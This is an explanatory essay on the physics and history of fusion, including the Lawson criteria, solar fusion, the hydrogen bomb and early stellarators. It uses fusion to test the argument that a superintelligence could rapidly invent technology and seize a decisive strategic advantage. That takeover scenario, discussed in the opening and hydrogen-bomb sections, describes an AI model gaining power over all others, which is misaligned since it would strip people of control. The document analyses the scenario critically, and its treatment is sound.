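# Stellar fusion as an existence proof, and why it has not yet produced fusion power

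## The argument from stars, and what a fusion power plant must achieve

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one. With the lightest elements, this releases about a million times as much energy per kilogram of fuel as fossil fuels do, and about four times as much as fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei that powers today's nuclear power stations. Fusion powers the Sun, the other stars and the hydrogen bomb. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from an American think tank, British physicists began experiments towards a fusion reactor in 1947, and the United States government began funding such work in 1951. Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that sells electricity.

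Stars are an existence proof of fusion, a working example that shows the process is physically possible. Some writers on artificial intelligence use existence proofs to argue that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, could quickly invent technologies far beyond ours. Fusion is a good test of that reasoning because the Sun shows that it is possible, the physics of the reaction is well understood, and there are more than seventy years of records of attempts to build a fusion device.

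### The argument in steps

The argument appears at length on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. There, If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* begins with living cells. Algae are solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, assemble whatever protein their instructions specify. If nature can do this, the reasoning goes, then engineers who are clever enough can do it too, and probably better. Take out the biology and the argument has four steps:

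1. Nature, or well-tested physical theory, shows that a process works.
2. So a device that uses the process is possible.
3. So a superintelligence could work out how to design and build the device.
4. So it could have the device soon, within months or a few years.

Birds are the familiar example for arguing from nature that a device is possible, since people watched them for centuries before anyone built an aircraft. Where nature offers no example, people can argue from theory instead. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

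The claim about design depends on how much of engineering can be done by thinking. If Anyone Builds It treats advanced nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and expects the testing to be fairly short. A companion page, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, defends that expectation. It grants that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for results. But it argues that a better thinker can learn more from old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many rough tests at once, or build something that will work whichever hypothesis is true. Its main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after better methods let it map most of the genome in the final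 two years.

The word "soon" matters because, on this account, an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to prevail over all others, by having such machinery a few months before anyone else. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, as expecting a population of superhuman AIs to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they start work.

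None of these writers treats the steps as a proof. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that physical possibility does not show that engineers will succeed, calls its view of nanotechnology a best guess, and adds that the book's main case does not depend on that view. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a related but more cautious claim, the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date, so one can accept it and still doubt that any particular technology will arrive soon. Bostrom also describes how it could fail, for instance if some technology were physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried.

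Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, find it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AIs much better very quickly. But whether many such AIs could then build a given technology in a couple of years depends on how hard that technology is, and the researchers complain that almost nobody works this out case by case. For fusion, at least, there is a long record of how hard it has been for people.

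### Four claims inside the word "possible"

"Fusion is possible" may mean any of these:

- The reaction occurs.
- Someone can build a device that makes it occur.
- The device gives out more energy than it takes in.
- The device is worth buying.

Starlight establishes the first claim but is little evidence for the rest. Laboratory experiments settled the second early. In 1933, experimenters used a particle accelerator to fire nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at one another, and fused about one in every 100 million. Their device produced fusion but was nowhere near a source of power. Ernest Rutherford, who led the work, dismissed the idea of getting energy from such transformations as "moonshine".

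Whether a fusion experiment produces net energy depends on which input is counted, the heat that reaches the fuel or the electricity that runs the machine. An experiment can release more energy than the fuel receives but far less than the machine uses.

A plant could also pass every energy test but produce power too expensive to sell, and nothing about stars helps predict whether that will happen. In IFP's pessimistic case, fusion may never be as cheap as gas turbines or future solar and geothermal power, because most designs would boil water to turn a turbine, as coal plants do, but with a heat source that has to run at hundreds of millions of degrees. In its optimistic case, many well-funded companies build up supply chains and drive costs down. IFP reports that even experts cannot say which case is right.

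### How nuclei fuse, and how to hold them

Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, more strongly as they get closer. At extremely short range, the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons inside a nucleus, overcomes this repulsion and pulls the nuclei together, releasing energy. To get that close, the nuclei must collide at very high speed.

Even fast nuclei mostly bounce off each other, so speed alone does not solve the problem. In an accelerator, each bounce wastes the energy that went into the beam, whereas a hot gas keeps that energy and its nuclei can collide millions more times. Almost all fusion research therefore concerns heat. At the temperatures required, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, which conducts electricity and responds to magnetic fields. Physicists give plasma temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV),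 a measure of energy per particle; 1 keV corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.

The easiest fusion reaction to use joins deuterium, whose nucleus has one proton and one neutron, to tritium, whose nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. This D-T reaction yields a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. The helium nucleus is charged, so a magnetic field can hold it in the plasma, where it transfers its energy to other particles through collisions. The neutron flies straight out because it has no charge for the field to act on. Four fifths of the energy therefore ends up in the surrounding structure, where a power plant would collect it as heat, and only one fifth stays in the plasma to keep the fuel hot.

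Something must also keep the fuel together. A solid wall would chill the plasma on contact and melt. IFP describes three alternatives:

- Gravity does the work in the Sun, but it is far too weak to confine a plasma in anything smaller than a star.
- Inertia will do if the reaction is quick enough. A bomb or a set of lasers squeezes the fuel so hard that much of it burns before it can fly apart. In the laser version, the beams (or X-rays that the beams produce) blast away the surface of a hollow pellet, which drives the rest inward. The centre ignites, and the burn spreads outward through the denser fuel around it.
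- Magnetic fields steer charged particles, and a field of the right shape can hold a thin plasma away from the walls for seconds or longer.

Stars are proof that fusion works, but engineers cannot build anything of a usable size that holds its fuel the way a star does.

### The Lawson criteria

In 1955 John Lawson, at the British atomic research establishment at Harwell, calculated how good the confinement has to be. The British government kept his report secret until 1957. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, rebuilt the calculation and extended it to modern experiments. The derivation below follows theirs, and finds the conditions under which the rate at which fusion heats the plasma matches or exceeds the rate at which the plasma loses heat.

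Take a cubic metre of plasma that contains n fuel nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons, all at temperature T. Each of the n/2 deuterium nuclei can react with any of the n/2 tritium nuclei, so the number of reactions per second is

n²⟨σv⟩ / 4.

The quantity ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, combines the chance that two nuclei fuse when they meet with the speed at which they approach, averaged over all the speeds present at temperature T. It climbs steeply as the plasma gets hotter. Only the helium nucleus heats the plasma. Writing Eα for its 3.5 MeV gives

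self-heating = n²⟨σv⟩Eα / 4.

On the other side of the ledger, electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for braking radiation, and it drains Cn²√T from each cubic metre, where C is a known constant. Suppose for a moment that the plasma loses heat in no other way. It can then sustain itself only if

⟨σv⟩Eα / 4 ≥ C√T.

The density cancels out, leaving a condition on temperature alone. Reactivity rises much faster than √T, and the two sides meet at 4.3 keV, about 50 million degrees. Below this "ideal ignition temperature", a D-T plasma radiates more energy than it produces, even with perfect insulation. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) arrives at the same figure, the lowest of the fuels it compares. Hydrogen-boron fuel, which is attractive because it releases its energy in charged particles, is the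 worst of them. If its electrons are as hot as its nuclei, it radiates more energy than it produces at every temperature, so it could ignite only if the electrons were kept much cooler.

Real plasmas also leak heat by conduction. The energy confinement time, τ, measures how slowly: it is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which the heat leaks away. Each particle carries 3T/2 on average, and the cubic metre holds 2n particles, so the heat content is 3nT and the leak is 3nT/τ. Ignition, the point at which self-heating covers every loss, now requires

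n²⟨σv⟩Eα / 4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ.

Dividing by n² and solving for nτ gives

nτ = 3T / (⟨σv⟩Eα/4 − C√T).

The right-hand side depends only on temperature, so each temperature has one required value of nτ. A designer can reach it with a dense plasma held briefly or a thin one held for longer. The lowest required value for D-T is 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, at 26 keV. *Gyrokinetic theory for particle transport in fusion plasmas* (2017) gives nearly the same threshold, 1.5 × 10²⁰ at about 20 keV.

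Temperature does not trade against the other two quantities in this way. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) therefore uses the plural "Lawson criteria" instead of "Lawson criterion", since the plasma has to satisfy one condition on temperature and another on nτ. The distinction matters because researchers often multiply all three quantities into a single score, the triple product nTτ. For D-T ignition, its minimum is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at 14 keV. Magnetic machines aim for roughly this temperature because it needs the least pressure, and high pressure is hard to confine with magnets. Nearly everyone starts with D-T because deuterium with helium-3 needs a triple product about eighteen times higher, and deuterium alone needs one nearly forty times higher.

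A high triple product can be misleading if the fuel is too cold to ignite. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that crushes magnetised fuel with a huge pulse of current, has achieved a triple product above 10²¹, which puts it level with breakeven on a simple chart of triple products. But its fuel reached only 2.6 keV, well below the minimum temperature for ignition under Lawson's balance.

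Here is the calculation for a typical magnetic plasma, with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, or some 170 million degrees. The ignition requirement hardly changes between 14 and 15 keV, so

τ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ / (10²⁰ × 15) ≈ 1.9 seconds.

The plasma must hold its heat for about two seconds. It is about 250,000 times thinner than air, but its pressure is nearly five atmospheres. Each cubic metre stores about 0.7 megajoules, leaks a little under 0.4 megawatts and radiates only another 0.02 megawatts. Fusion must release about 2 megawatts per cubic metre to replace these losses, because neutrons carry away four fifths of the energy. Producing only as much fusion power as the outside heating supplies is far easier, and requires the plasma to hold its heat for about 0.3 seconds. These figures assume a pure plasma at uniform temperature and density. In a real machine, the plasma is cooler towards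 the edge, and stray atoms from the walls dilute the fuel and make it radiate more, so the centre has to do better than this.

In laser fusion, τ is instead the time the compressed fuel stays together. The dense outer shell traps most of the radiation, so the simplest estimate ignores losses and requires the helium nuclei to deliver as much energy as the hot centre already contains. That gives nτ = 12T/(⟨σv⟩Eα). Since τ is a tiny fraction of a second, the density n must be enormous.

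Wurzel and Hsu used these formulas to compare experiments across the whole field. They collected densities, temperatures and confinement times, almost all from peer-reviewed papers, and plotted each experiment against curves of equal energy gain. They required all three values to come from a single shot or from closely reproduced ones, which ruled out combining the best temperature from one shot with the best density from an unrelated one. For machines that ran without tritium, the curves show the gain a D-T plasma would have reached in the same condition. Some of the plotted values rely on estimates, because some early papers reported only the electron temperature or only averages over the whole plasma. Wurzel and Hsu also warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time, which overstates the result.

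### What counts as a gain

Lawson's formulas describe only the plasma. A power station also loses some of the electricity supplied to its heaters or lasers, and more than half of the heat supplied to its turbine. Researchers therefore use several ratios of energy output to input, and "net energy" in a headline may refer to any of them.

| Measure | Energy out | Energy in |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Fusion energy | Heating that the fuel absorbs |
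| Scientific gain (Q) | Fusion energy | Heating delivered to the plasma or target |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy | Electricity drawn to run the machine |
| Engineering gain | Electricity left over for the grid | Electricity fed back to run the machine |

Fuel gain and scientific gain are nearly equal in magnetic machines because the plasma absorbs about 90 percent of the heating. They differ greatly in laser fusion. When the beams heat a metal case around the pellet, the imploding fuel absorbs only about 1 percent of the laser energy.

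"Ignition" also has two meanings. In a magnetic plasma, it means that self-heating is enough to keep the plasma hot, so the outside heating can go to zero and Q to infinity. For laser experiments, a 1997 review by the US National Academies settled a long disagreement by defining ignition as more fusion energy out than laser energy in, or Q above 1 (laser researchers call this ratio target gain). The National Ignition Facility in California met that definition in December 2022. A magnetic plant could run well without igniting, as long as Q is high. In the example above, a confinement time of about 1.5 seconds would give a Q of 20. Wurzel and Hsu note that a laser plant probably does have to ignite its fuel, because it cannot otherwise reach the gains it needs.

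How high must Q be? Follow one unit of electricity through the plant. The heaters deliver a fraction h of it to the plasma, fusion adds Q times that amount, and the turbine turns a fraction g of the total heat back into electricity. Subtract the unit that has to go round again, and

engineering gain = gh(Q + 1) − 1.

A steam turbine gives a g of about 0.4. Magnetic heating should reach an h of at least 0.5, and at 0.5 the plant breaks even on electricity when Q is 4. Lasers suitable for a power plant might reach an h of 0.1, which raises the break-even Q to 24. At a Q of 1, such a laser plant would generate 8 percent of the electricity it used.

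A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell. Wurzel and Hsu suggest as a rule of thumb that the wall-plug gain, h times Q, should be at least 10. That means a Q of about 20 for magnetic plants and about 100 for laser plants. Either kind of plant would then send roughly three units of electricity to the grid for every unit it uses itself. They would regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, although a steam-driven plant at that level would still use more electricity than it made.

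These thresholds depend on a plant's engineering. A design that could recover 95 percent of its output as electricity and reheat the plasma with 90 percent efficiency could produce net power at a Q of only 0.5. Wurzel and Hsu give a plant's cost and public acceptance as much weight as Q. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower proven temperatures and confinement than the leading machines because they expect those designs to be easier to make affordable and acceptable to the public.

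## The Sun and the hydrogen bomb: two working examples of fusion

Around 1920, astronomers began to suspect that the Sun runs on fusion, before anyone had knowingly fused two nuclei in a laboratory. The hydrogen bomb followed in 1952. The Sun and the bomb both release far more fusion energy than any reactor has, under conditions that a power plant cannot reproduce.

### How the Sun became evidence

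The standard nineteenth-century explanation of sunlight was that the Sun slowly shrinks under its own weight, converting gravitational energy into heat. Lord Kelvin calculated that shrinkage could have kept the Sun shining for only about 20 million years, but geologists thought the Earth was far older than that. In August 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington took up the problem in a lecture, *The Internal Constitution of the Stars* (1920).

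Eddington tested whether shrinkage could power a star without relying on geology. The star Delta Cephei brightens and fades every few days, probably because it pulsates, and the period of the pulsation depends on the star's density. If shrinkage supplied the light, the density would rise by at least 1 percent in forty years, and the period would shorten by about 40 seconds every year. Astronomers had timed the star since 1785 and found a change of at most a tenth of a second a year. This was no more than 1/400 of the required rate, so most of the star's energy had to come from another source.

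Francis Aston, an experimenter at Cambridge, had just found that a helium atom weighs about 1 part in 120 less than four hydrogen atoms. If stars build helium out of hydrogen, the missing mass must leave as energy, and Eddington reckoned that a star containing only 5 percent hydrogen would have more than enough energy. He had no direct evidence that stars do this, but Ernest Rutherford had recently broken up nitrogen and oxygen nuclei at Cambridge, and Eddington argued that what Rutherford could do "may not be too difficult in the sun". He added that the idea brought people a little nearer to controlling this energy, "for the well-being of the human race—or for its suicide".

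Critics replied that stars are too cool to make helium. In his 1926 book, also called *The internal constitution of the stars*, Eddington answered that helium exists, so something must have made it somewhere, and told them to "go and find a hotter place". This is an existence proof in its barest form, since it gives a reason to believe that a process happens without indicating how.

The critics had a point. Do the Math's *Nuclear Fusion*, an essay on a physics blog, estimates that two protons would have to approach at 20 million metres per second to touch, which requires a temperature of about 5 billion degrees. The centre of the Sun is at 16 million degrees. Protons can still fuse there because quantum mechanics allows a particle to pass occasionally through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. George Gamow used this "tunnelling" in the late 1920s to explain radioactive decay. Robert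 Atkinson and Fritz Houtermans then applied it to stars, as Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2022) recount in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory.

*Solar fusion III*, a review of the Sun's reactions by Acharya, Aliotta and colleagues (2024), gives the modern formula. At a given temperature T, the reactivity ⟨σv⟩ is proportional to

∫ S(E) exp(−b/√E − E/T) dE.

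E is the energy of a collision and b grows with the charges of the two nuclei. The term with b is the chance of tunnelling, which rises with energy. The term with T reflects how many collisions have that much energy, which falls. S(E), the S-factor, covers everything else, chiefly how readily the nuclei react once they meet. The two exponentials together peak at

E = (bT/2)^(2/3).

For two protons, b is about 22 when energies are in keV, and the Sun's central temperature is about 1.4 keV, so the peak lies near 6 keV. Protons would need hundreds of keV to get over the barrier without tunnelling. Most solar fusion therefore involves protons that move faster than average but still far too slowly to fuse without it.

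In *Energy Production in Stars* (1939), Hans Bethe went through the reactions of the light nuclei one by one and found only two routes that could matter in ordinary stars. Two protons can join to make deuterium, which captures further protons on the way to helium. Or a carbon nucleus can absorb four protons in turn and release a helium nucleus, becoming carbon again. Bethe wrongly attributed most of the Sun's energy to the carbon route. Acharya and colleagues attribute 99 percent of the Sun's hydrogen burning to the first route, the proton-proton chain. Bethe took the Sun's centre to be 19 million degrees, hot enough for the carbon route to dominate. But he also thought the two routes were about equal at 16 million degrees, so his rate for carbon must have been too high as well.

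Confirmation took much longer. The reactions give off neutrinos, nearly all of which fly straight out of the Sun. Physicists began looking for them in 1967 with a detector in the Homestake mine in South Dakota, and found about a third of the expected number. For three decades they could not be sure whether their model of the Sun or their understanding of neutrinos was wrong. Soon after 2000, about fifty years after the first hydrogen bomb, they settled that the error was in their understanding of neutrinos, many of which change type on the way to Earth and so went undetected at Homestake. Experiments have now measured the neutrinos from the main branches of the chain, some of them to within a few percent.

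### Laboratory fusion and Rutherford's "moonshine"

Oliphant, Harteck and Rutherford (1934) reported the first fusion of deuterium in *Transmutation Effects Observed with Heavy Hydrogen*. They found that the reaction has two about equally likely outcomes, one of which produces tritium, and that each releases several million electronvolts.

IFP dates this experiment to 1933 and treats Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as his verdict on it. But he made the remark in a speech that The Times reported on 12 September 1933, six months before the Cambridge group announced its result. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post that reprints the report, points out that Rutherford was discussing beams of protons from a new accelerator. He granted that a single collision might yield far more energy than the proton carried, and denied only that the average collision would. He was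 right about beams, because bounces waste nearly all of their energy. The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might offer a better way, and played down the prospect because he feared it could lead to a weapon.

Whatever the motive for the remark, people soon took an accurate statement about one method as a statement about nuclear energy in general. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, was thinking about the remark that autumn when he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which avoids the repulsion by using neutrons.

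### Why the Sun works

The weight of the Sun's outer layers confines its fuel without walls or magnets, squeezing the centre to about 150 times the density of water at a pressure of some 240 billion atmospheres. If fusion at the centre ran too fast, the extra heat would make the centre expand and cool, which would slow the fusion down again.

The Sun's fuel reacts very slowly. Two protons cannot stay together as a nucleus, so one of them has to turn into a neutron during their brief collision. Only the weak nuclear force can cause that change, and it almost never acts quickly enough. Bethe calculated that a proton in the Sun takes 120 billion years on average to fuse, whereas the resulting deuterium fuses with another proton in about two seconds. The modern figure for the first step is nearer 10 billion years. Electrical repulsion explains little of the difference between the two steps. The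 S-factors in *Solar fusion III* show that, even with repulsion set aside, the first step is about 5 × 10¹⁷ times less likely than the second. Acharya and colleagues note that the first step is too rare to measure in a laboratory, so astronomers have to take its rate from theory.

Because fusion in the Sun releases heat so slowly, the Sun stays hot only if it also loses heat slowly. Eddington compared a star to a sieve, because its matter absorbs or deflects light many times before the light escapes. He estimated that stellar gas as thin as air would stop more than half the radiation within 20 centimetres. The Sun is far denser than that and 700,000 kilometres deep. If fusion stopped, the Sun could shine on its stored heat for about 20 million years, the figure Kelvin gave. This is roughly the Sun's energy confinement time, the quantity used in the Lawson criteria, compared with the two seconds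 or so that the magnetic plasma in the earlier worked example needed.

Trapped light also explains how the Sun can burn at 1.4 keV although a D-T plasma on Earth cannot ignite below 4.3 keV. The 4.3 keV limit applies when X-rays escape as soon as the electrons emit them, as they do from any plasma thin enough for magnets to hold. In the Sun, the surrounding gas absorbs them.

### The power density of the core

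The Sun is bright because it is big. Its centre produces about 276 watts per cubic metre, according to Physics Forums' *Power in Sun's Core*. Steve Dutch's *Earth Data* gives 230 watts for the innermost 2 percent of the radius, which is consistent because output falls with distance from the centre. Averaged over the innermost 20 percent of the radius, where about 94 percent of the energy originates, output is only 30 watts per cubic metre. By comparison, a person at rest gives off roughly 1,400 watts per cubic metre of body.

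ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power. At the power density of the Sun's centre, that would take

500,000,000 / 276 ≈ 1.8 million cubic metres

of plasma, a ball 150 metres across. At the density of the Sun's centre, it would weigh nearly 300 million tonnes. At the average for the core, the volume rises to about 17 million cubic metres. ITER's plasma will fill about 830 cubic metres, so each of them must produce some 600,000 watts, around 2,200 times as much as at the centre of the Sun.

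Do the Math makes the same point by counting collisions. It roughly estimates that protons in the Sun's core collide 10⁶⁴ times a second, and that only one collision in 10²⁶ has to result in fusion. A reactor has far fewer nuclei, so each must be much more likely to react. That requires a different fuel (D-T), a temperature about ten times that of the Sun's centre, and confinement by magnets or inertia instead of gravity.

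Of the four claims that "fusion is possible" may stand for, the Sun fully establishes only that the reaction occurs. It also shows that a plasma can keep itself hot by fusion if it is as massive as a star. But no reactor could use the Sun's reaction. The evidence for deuterium-tritium (D-T) fusion came from experiments on Earth, most of them funded by people who wanted a bomb.

### From the first idea to the bomb, 1941 to 1955

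In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller, a fellow physicist at Columbia University, that a fission explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, though nobody had yet built a fission bomb. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether a fission bomb was feasible. Chadwick and colleagues write that, by tradition, the group settled the question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. The theorists came away convinced that at least one method "can be guaranteed to work", but it took another ten years to produce a working hydrogen bomb.

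At the same meeting, Emil Konopinski proposed tritium as a fuel. Teller later called this an inspired guess, but in a 1986 recording that Chadwick and colleagues found in the Los Alamos archive, Konopinski says he knew of pre-war evidence. They think this evidence was a forgotten 1938 paper by Arthur Ruhlig of the University of Michigan. Ruhlig had been fusing deuterium with deuterium when he noticed a few neutrons with more energy than that reaction could give them. He inferred that some of the tritium he was making had then fused with deuterium. Modern calculations suggest his figure for these neutrons was at least a hundred times too high, though his inference was probably right.

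Checking this required making tritium, which hardly exists in nature. Berkeley's cyclotron produced a sample, which a team at Purdue University used in 1943 to measure the D-T reaction for the first time. The result was so large that at first Bethe did not believe it. In 1945 and 1946 Egon Bretscher repeated the measurement at Los Alamos with tritium from a reactor, and found that at the energies that matter D-T fusion is a hundred times more likely than fusion of deuterium alone. This is because deuterium and tritium briefly form a nucleus of five particles, which happens to have an energy level within 0.05 MeV of the energy they bring to it. According to Chadwick and colleagues, nobody could have predicted this before the measurements. Most reactor designs since then have relied on it.

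The hydrogen bomb had low priority for some years after the war. Then the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, against the advice of a scientific committee that Oppenheimer chaired. Within months, calculations showed that the scheme Teller had favoured since the war would probably fizzle out. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that would work. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 at Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific. The explosion equalled 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Its fusion fuel was deuterium, which chemists had discovered 21 years before, according to Physics Today's *1932 a watershed year in nuclear physics*.

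The Soviet Union exploded a device that used some fusion on 12 August 1953. It yielded the equivalent of about 400,000 tons of TNT, most of it from fission, and its design could not be enlarged much further. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a true hydrogen bomb, which yielded the equivalent of 1.6 million tons.

How long the American lead lasted depends on what counts:

| From | To | Lead |
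|---|---|---|
| First American test, November 1952 | First Soviet device with some fusion, August 1953 | 9 months |
| First American test, November 1952 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, November 1955 | 3 years |
| First American test of a design light enough for an aircraft, March 1954 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, November 1955 | Under 21 months |

The last interval is perhaps the fairest measure of military advantage, since the 1952 device weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could have carried it. The United States did not prevail over the Soviet Union in any of these periods, because the Soviet Union already had fission bombs and a lead in explosive power did not protect against them.

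### Why an explosion was easier than a power plant

Lawson's product of density and confinement time explains much of the difference. D-T fuel needs a product of at least 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. Liquid hydrogen has about 5 × 10²⁸ nuclei per cubic metre, so at that density

1.6 × 10²⁰ / (5 × 10²⁸) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ seconds

would be enough. In three billionths of a second, even nuclei at fusion temperatures travel only a few millimetres, so a larger lump of fuel stays together through its own inertia. Nobody has to hold it. What is hard is to heat it before it flies apart, and a fission explosion delivers enough energy quickly enough to do that.

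A bomb also avoids most of the problems that make a power plant difficult. It only has to work once, so its materials need not survive, and nobody has to collect the heat or use the neutrons to make new tritium. Efficiency hardly matters either, because the energy released doesn't have to power another explosion. A magnetic machine, by contrast, has to hold a thin plasma in place for seconds, which leaves plenty of time for a small disturbance to grow.

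The hydrogen bomb proved more than the Sun does, because it showed that people can build a device that makes fusion happen on a large scale, and that fusion can release much more energy than it takes to start it. This was true even in the 1952 test, although most of the total energy there came from fission. Governments also found the device worth buying, but for its destructive power. The bomb did not show that anyone could release the same energy slowly or in small amounts.

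A hydrogen bomb cannot be made small enough for a power station to contain, because it needs a fission trigger. A fission chain reaction dies out unless there is enough uranium or plutonium to catch the neutrons, which limits how small the trigger can be, however little fusion fuel goes with it. Even a small nuclear explosion, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules. A plant that produced 500 megawatts of heat from such explosions would need one about every two hours and twenty minutes, each with its own fission trigger. In the 1970s, physicists at Los Alamos studied a scheme of this kind, Project PACER, which would have set off bombs in an underground cavern and drawn off the heat, but nobody built it. Laser fusion, which grew out of weapons research, replaces the trigger with lasers, so the fuel can shrink to a pellet.

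### How quickly did fusion produce a weapon?

The hydrogen bomb complicates the claim that fusion is a technology that never arrived. It came eighteen years after the first laboratory fusion of deuterium and less than three years after Truman's decision to develop it. It was a weapon of great strategic importance, the sort of invention people fear could give a superintelligence a decisive strategic advantage. On this reading, electricity is the wrong test because governments quickly got what they most wanted from fusion, and a forecaster in 1934 who thought only about power stations would have missed the danger.

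Only the last stage of the hydrogen bomb's development was quick. The bomb needed a fission bomb to ignite it, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first fission bombs, had spent about 2 billion dollars and employed well over 100,000 people at its height. Tritium had to come from reactors. Fermi started the first reactor in December 1942, but according to Chadwick and colleagues, it took two more years to put that method of making tritium into practice because plutonium had priority. The theorists at Berkeley could not have built the weapon they guaranteed in 1942, and their guarantee meant little because the design that eventually worked was a different one.

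The reply seems right about what the speed depended on, but the progress was still fast. Once the reactors, the fission bombs and the laboratories existed, the project still lacked a good idea for a time, and the test followed about twenty months after Teller and Ulam had one. A much better thinker might have had the idea sooner, but would still have needed the factories and a measurement of the D-T reaction.

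IFP notes that physicists had built a fission reactor within four years of discovering fission, and that the hydrogen bomb's success made it seem that fusion power might come just as quickly. Several of the people who started the American and Soviet reactor programmes in the early 1950s came straight from work on the bomb, which did not require holding a plasma in place.

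## ZETA and the first stellarators: plasma instabilities defeat the early designs, 1951 to 1968

In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Ronald Richter, a physicist working in Argentina, had produced controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it prompted Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton University, to consider how magnets might hold a hot plasma. Spitzer was planning hydrogen bomb research with his colleague John Wheeler at the time. He began working on the problem during a skiing holiday, and on 11 May he took a design to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission gave him $50,000 for the first year, according to Hammett's *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy* (2024), a lecture by a Princeton physicist.

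### Spitzer's plan

A charged particle in a magnetic field circles around a field line while sliding freely along it. In a straight tube it soon leaves through one of the ends. Joining the ends into a ring prevents this, but the coils crowd together on the inside of the ring and make the field stronger there. A particle circles more tightly where the field is stronger, so its circles no longer close, and it drifts up or down depending on its charge. Nuclei and electrons therefore separate, and the electric field between them pushes the whole plasma outward into the wall. In his stellarator, Spitzer twisted the ring into a figure of eight so that the drift in one bend would cancel the drift in the other.

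According to IFP, he planned three machines. Model A would heat a plasma to a million degrees and show whether magnets could hold it. Model B would be larger, and Model C would reach 100 million degrees and essentially be a prototype power reactor. The plan allowed four years to determine whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, Model C would be running within a decade.

Spitzer's first calculations were encouraging. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (Stix, 1998) summarises his first report, of July 1951, in which he considered a D-T plasma half a metre in radius at 100 million degrees. Each centimetre of the plasma's length would release 37,000 watts of fusion power, and would lose 510 watts as X-rays and at most 530 watts through particles leaking across the field. Only a fifth of the fusion power would stay in the plasma, but even that, about 7,400 watts,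 would be seven times the losses.

The leakage estimate assumed that each particle follows its field line independently until a collision knocks it onto a neighbouring one. Collisions are rare in a hot plasma, so the leak would be slow. Spitzer's team assumed adequate confinement when it designed a full power station, Model D, with engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse. The only stellarator working at the time was Model A, a glass tube five centimetres wide. The team's 281-page report of August 1954 described Model D as a machine 165 metres around, with 20,000 tons of magnet coils, that would supply at least 600 megawatts to the grid.

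Model A reached about half the temperature Spitzer expected, and its plasma escaped far faster than he had calculated. Model B reached a million degrees but leaked just as badly. Large numbers of particles create their own electric and magnetic fields, which can move the plasma as a whole.

### Why a pinched plasma breaks up

British physicists had started with a simpler idea, the pinch effect. Electric currents that flow in the same direction attract each other, so a strong current through a plasma squeezes it into a narrow column, away from the walls. The current also heats the plasma, and for a given amount of plasma, the temperature that a pinch can hold rises with the square of the current. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes calculations by Peter Thonemann and W. T. Cowhig at Oxford, which suggested that 200,000 amperes would produce detectable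 fusion if no instabilities arose.

They do arise, for reasons that need little mathematics. At the surface of a column of radius r carrying a current I, the magnetic field is

B = μ₀I / 2πr,

where μ₀ is a constant. It presses inward with a pressure of B²/2μ₀, which is proportional to 1/r². Suppose the column becomes 10 percent narrower at one point. The same current still flows through the neck, so the pressure there rises by 23 percent. The plasma inside cannot push back much harder, because it can escape along the column to either side, and the neck closes. Physicists call this the sausage instability, after the string of bulges it produces.

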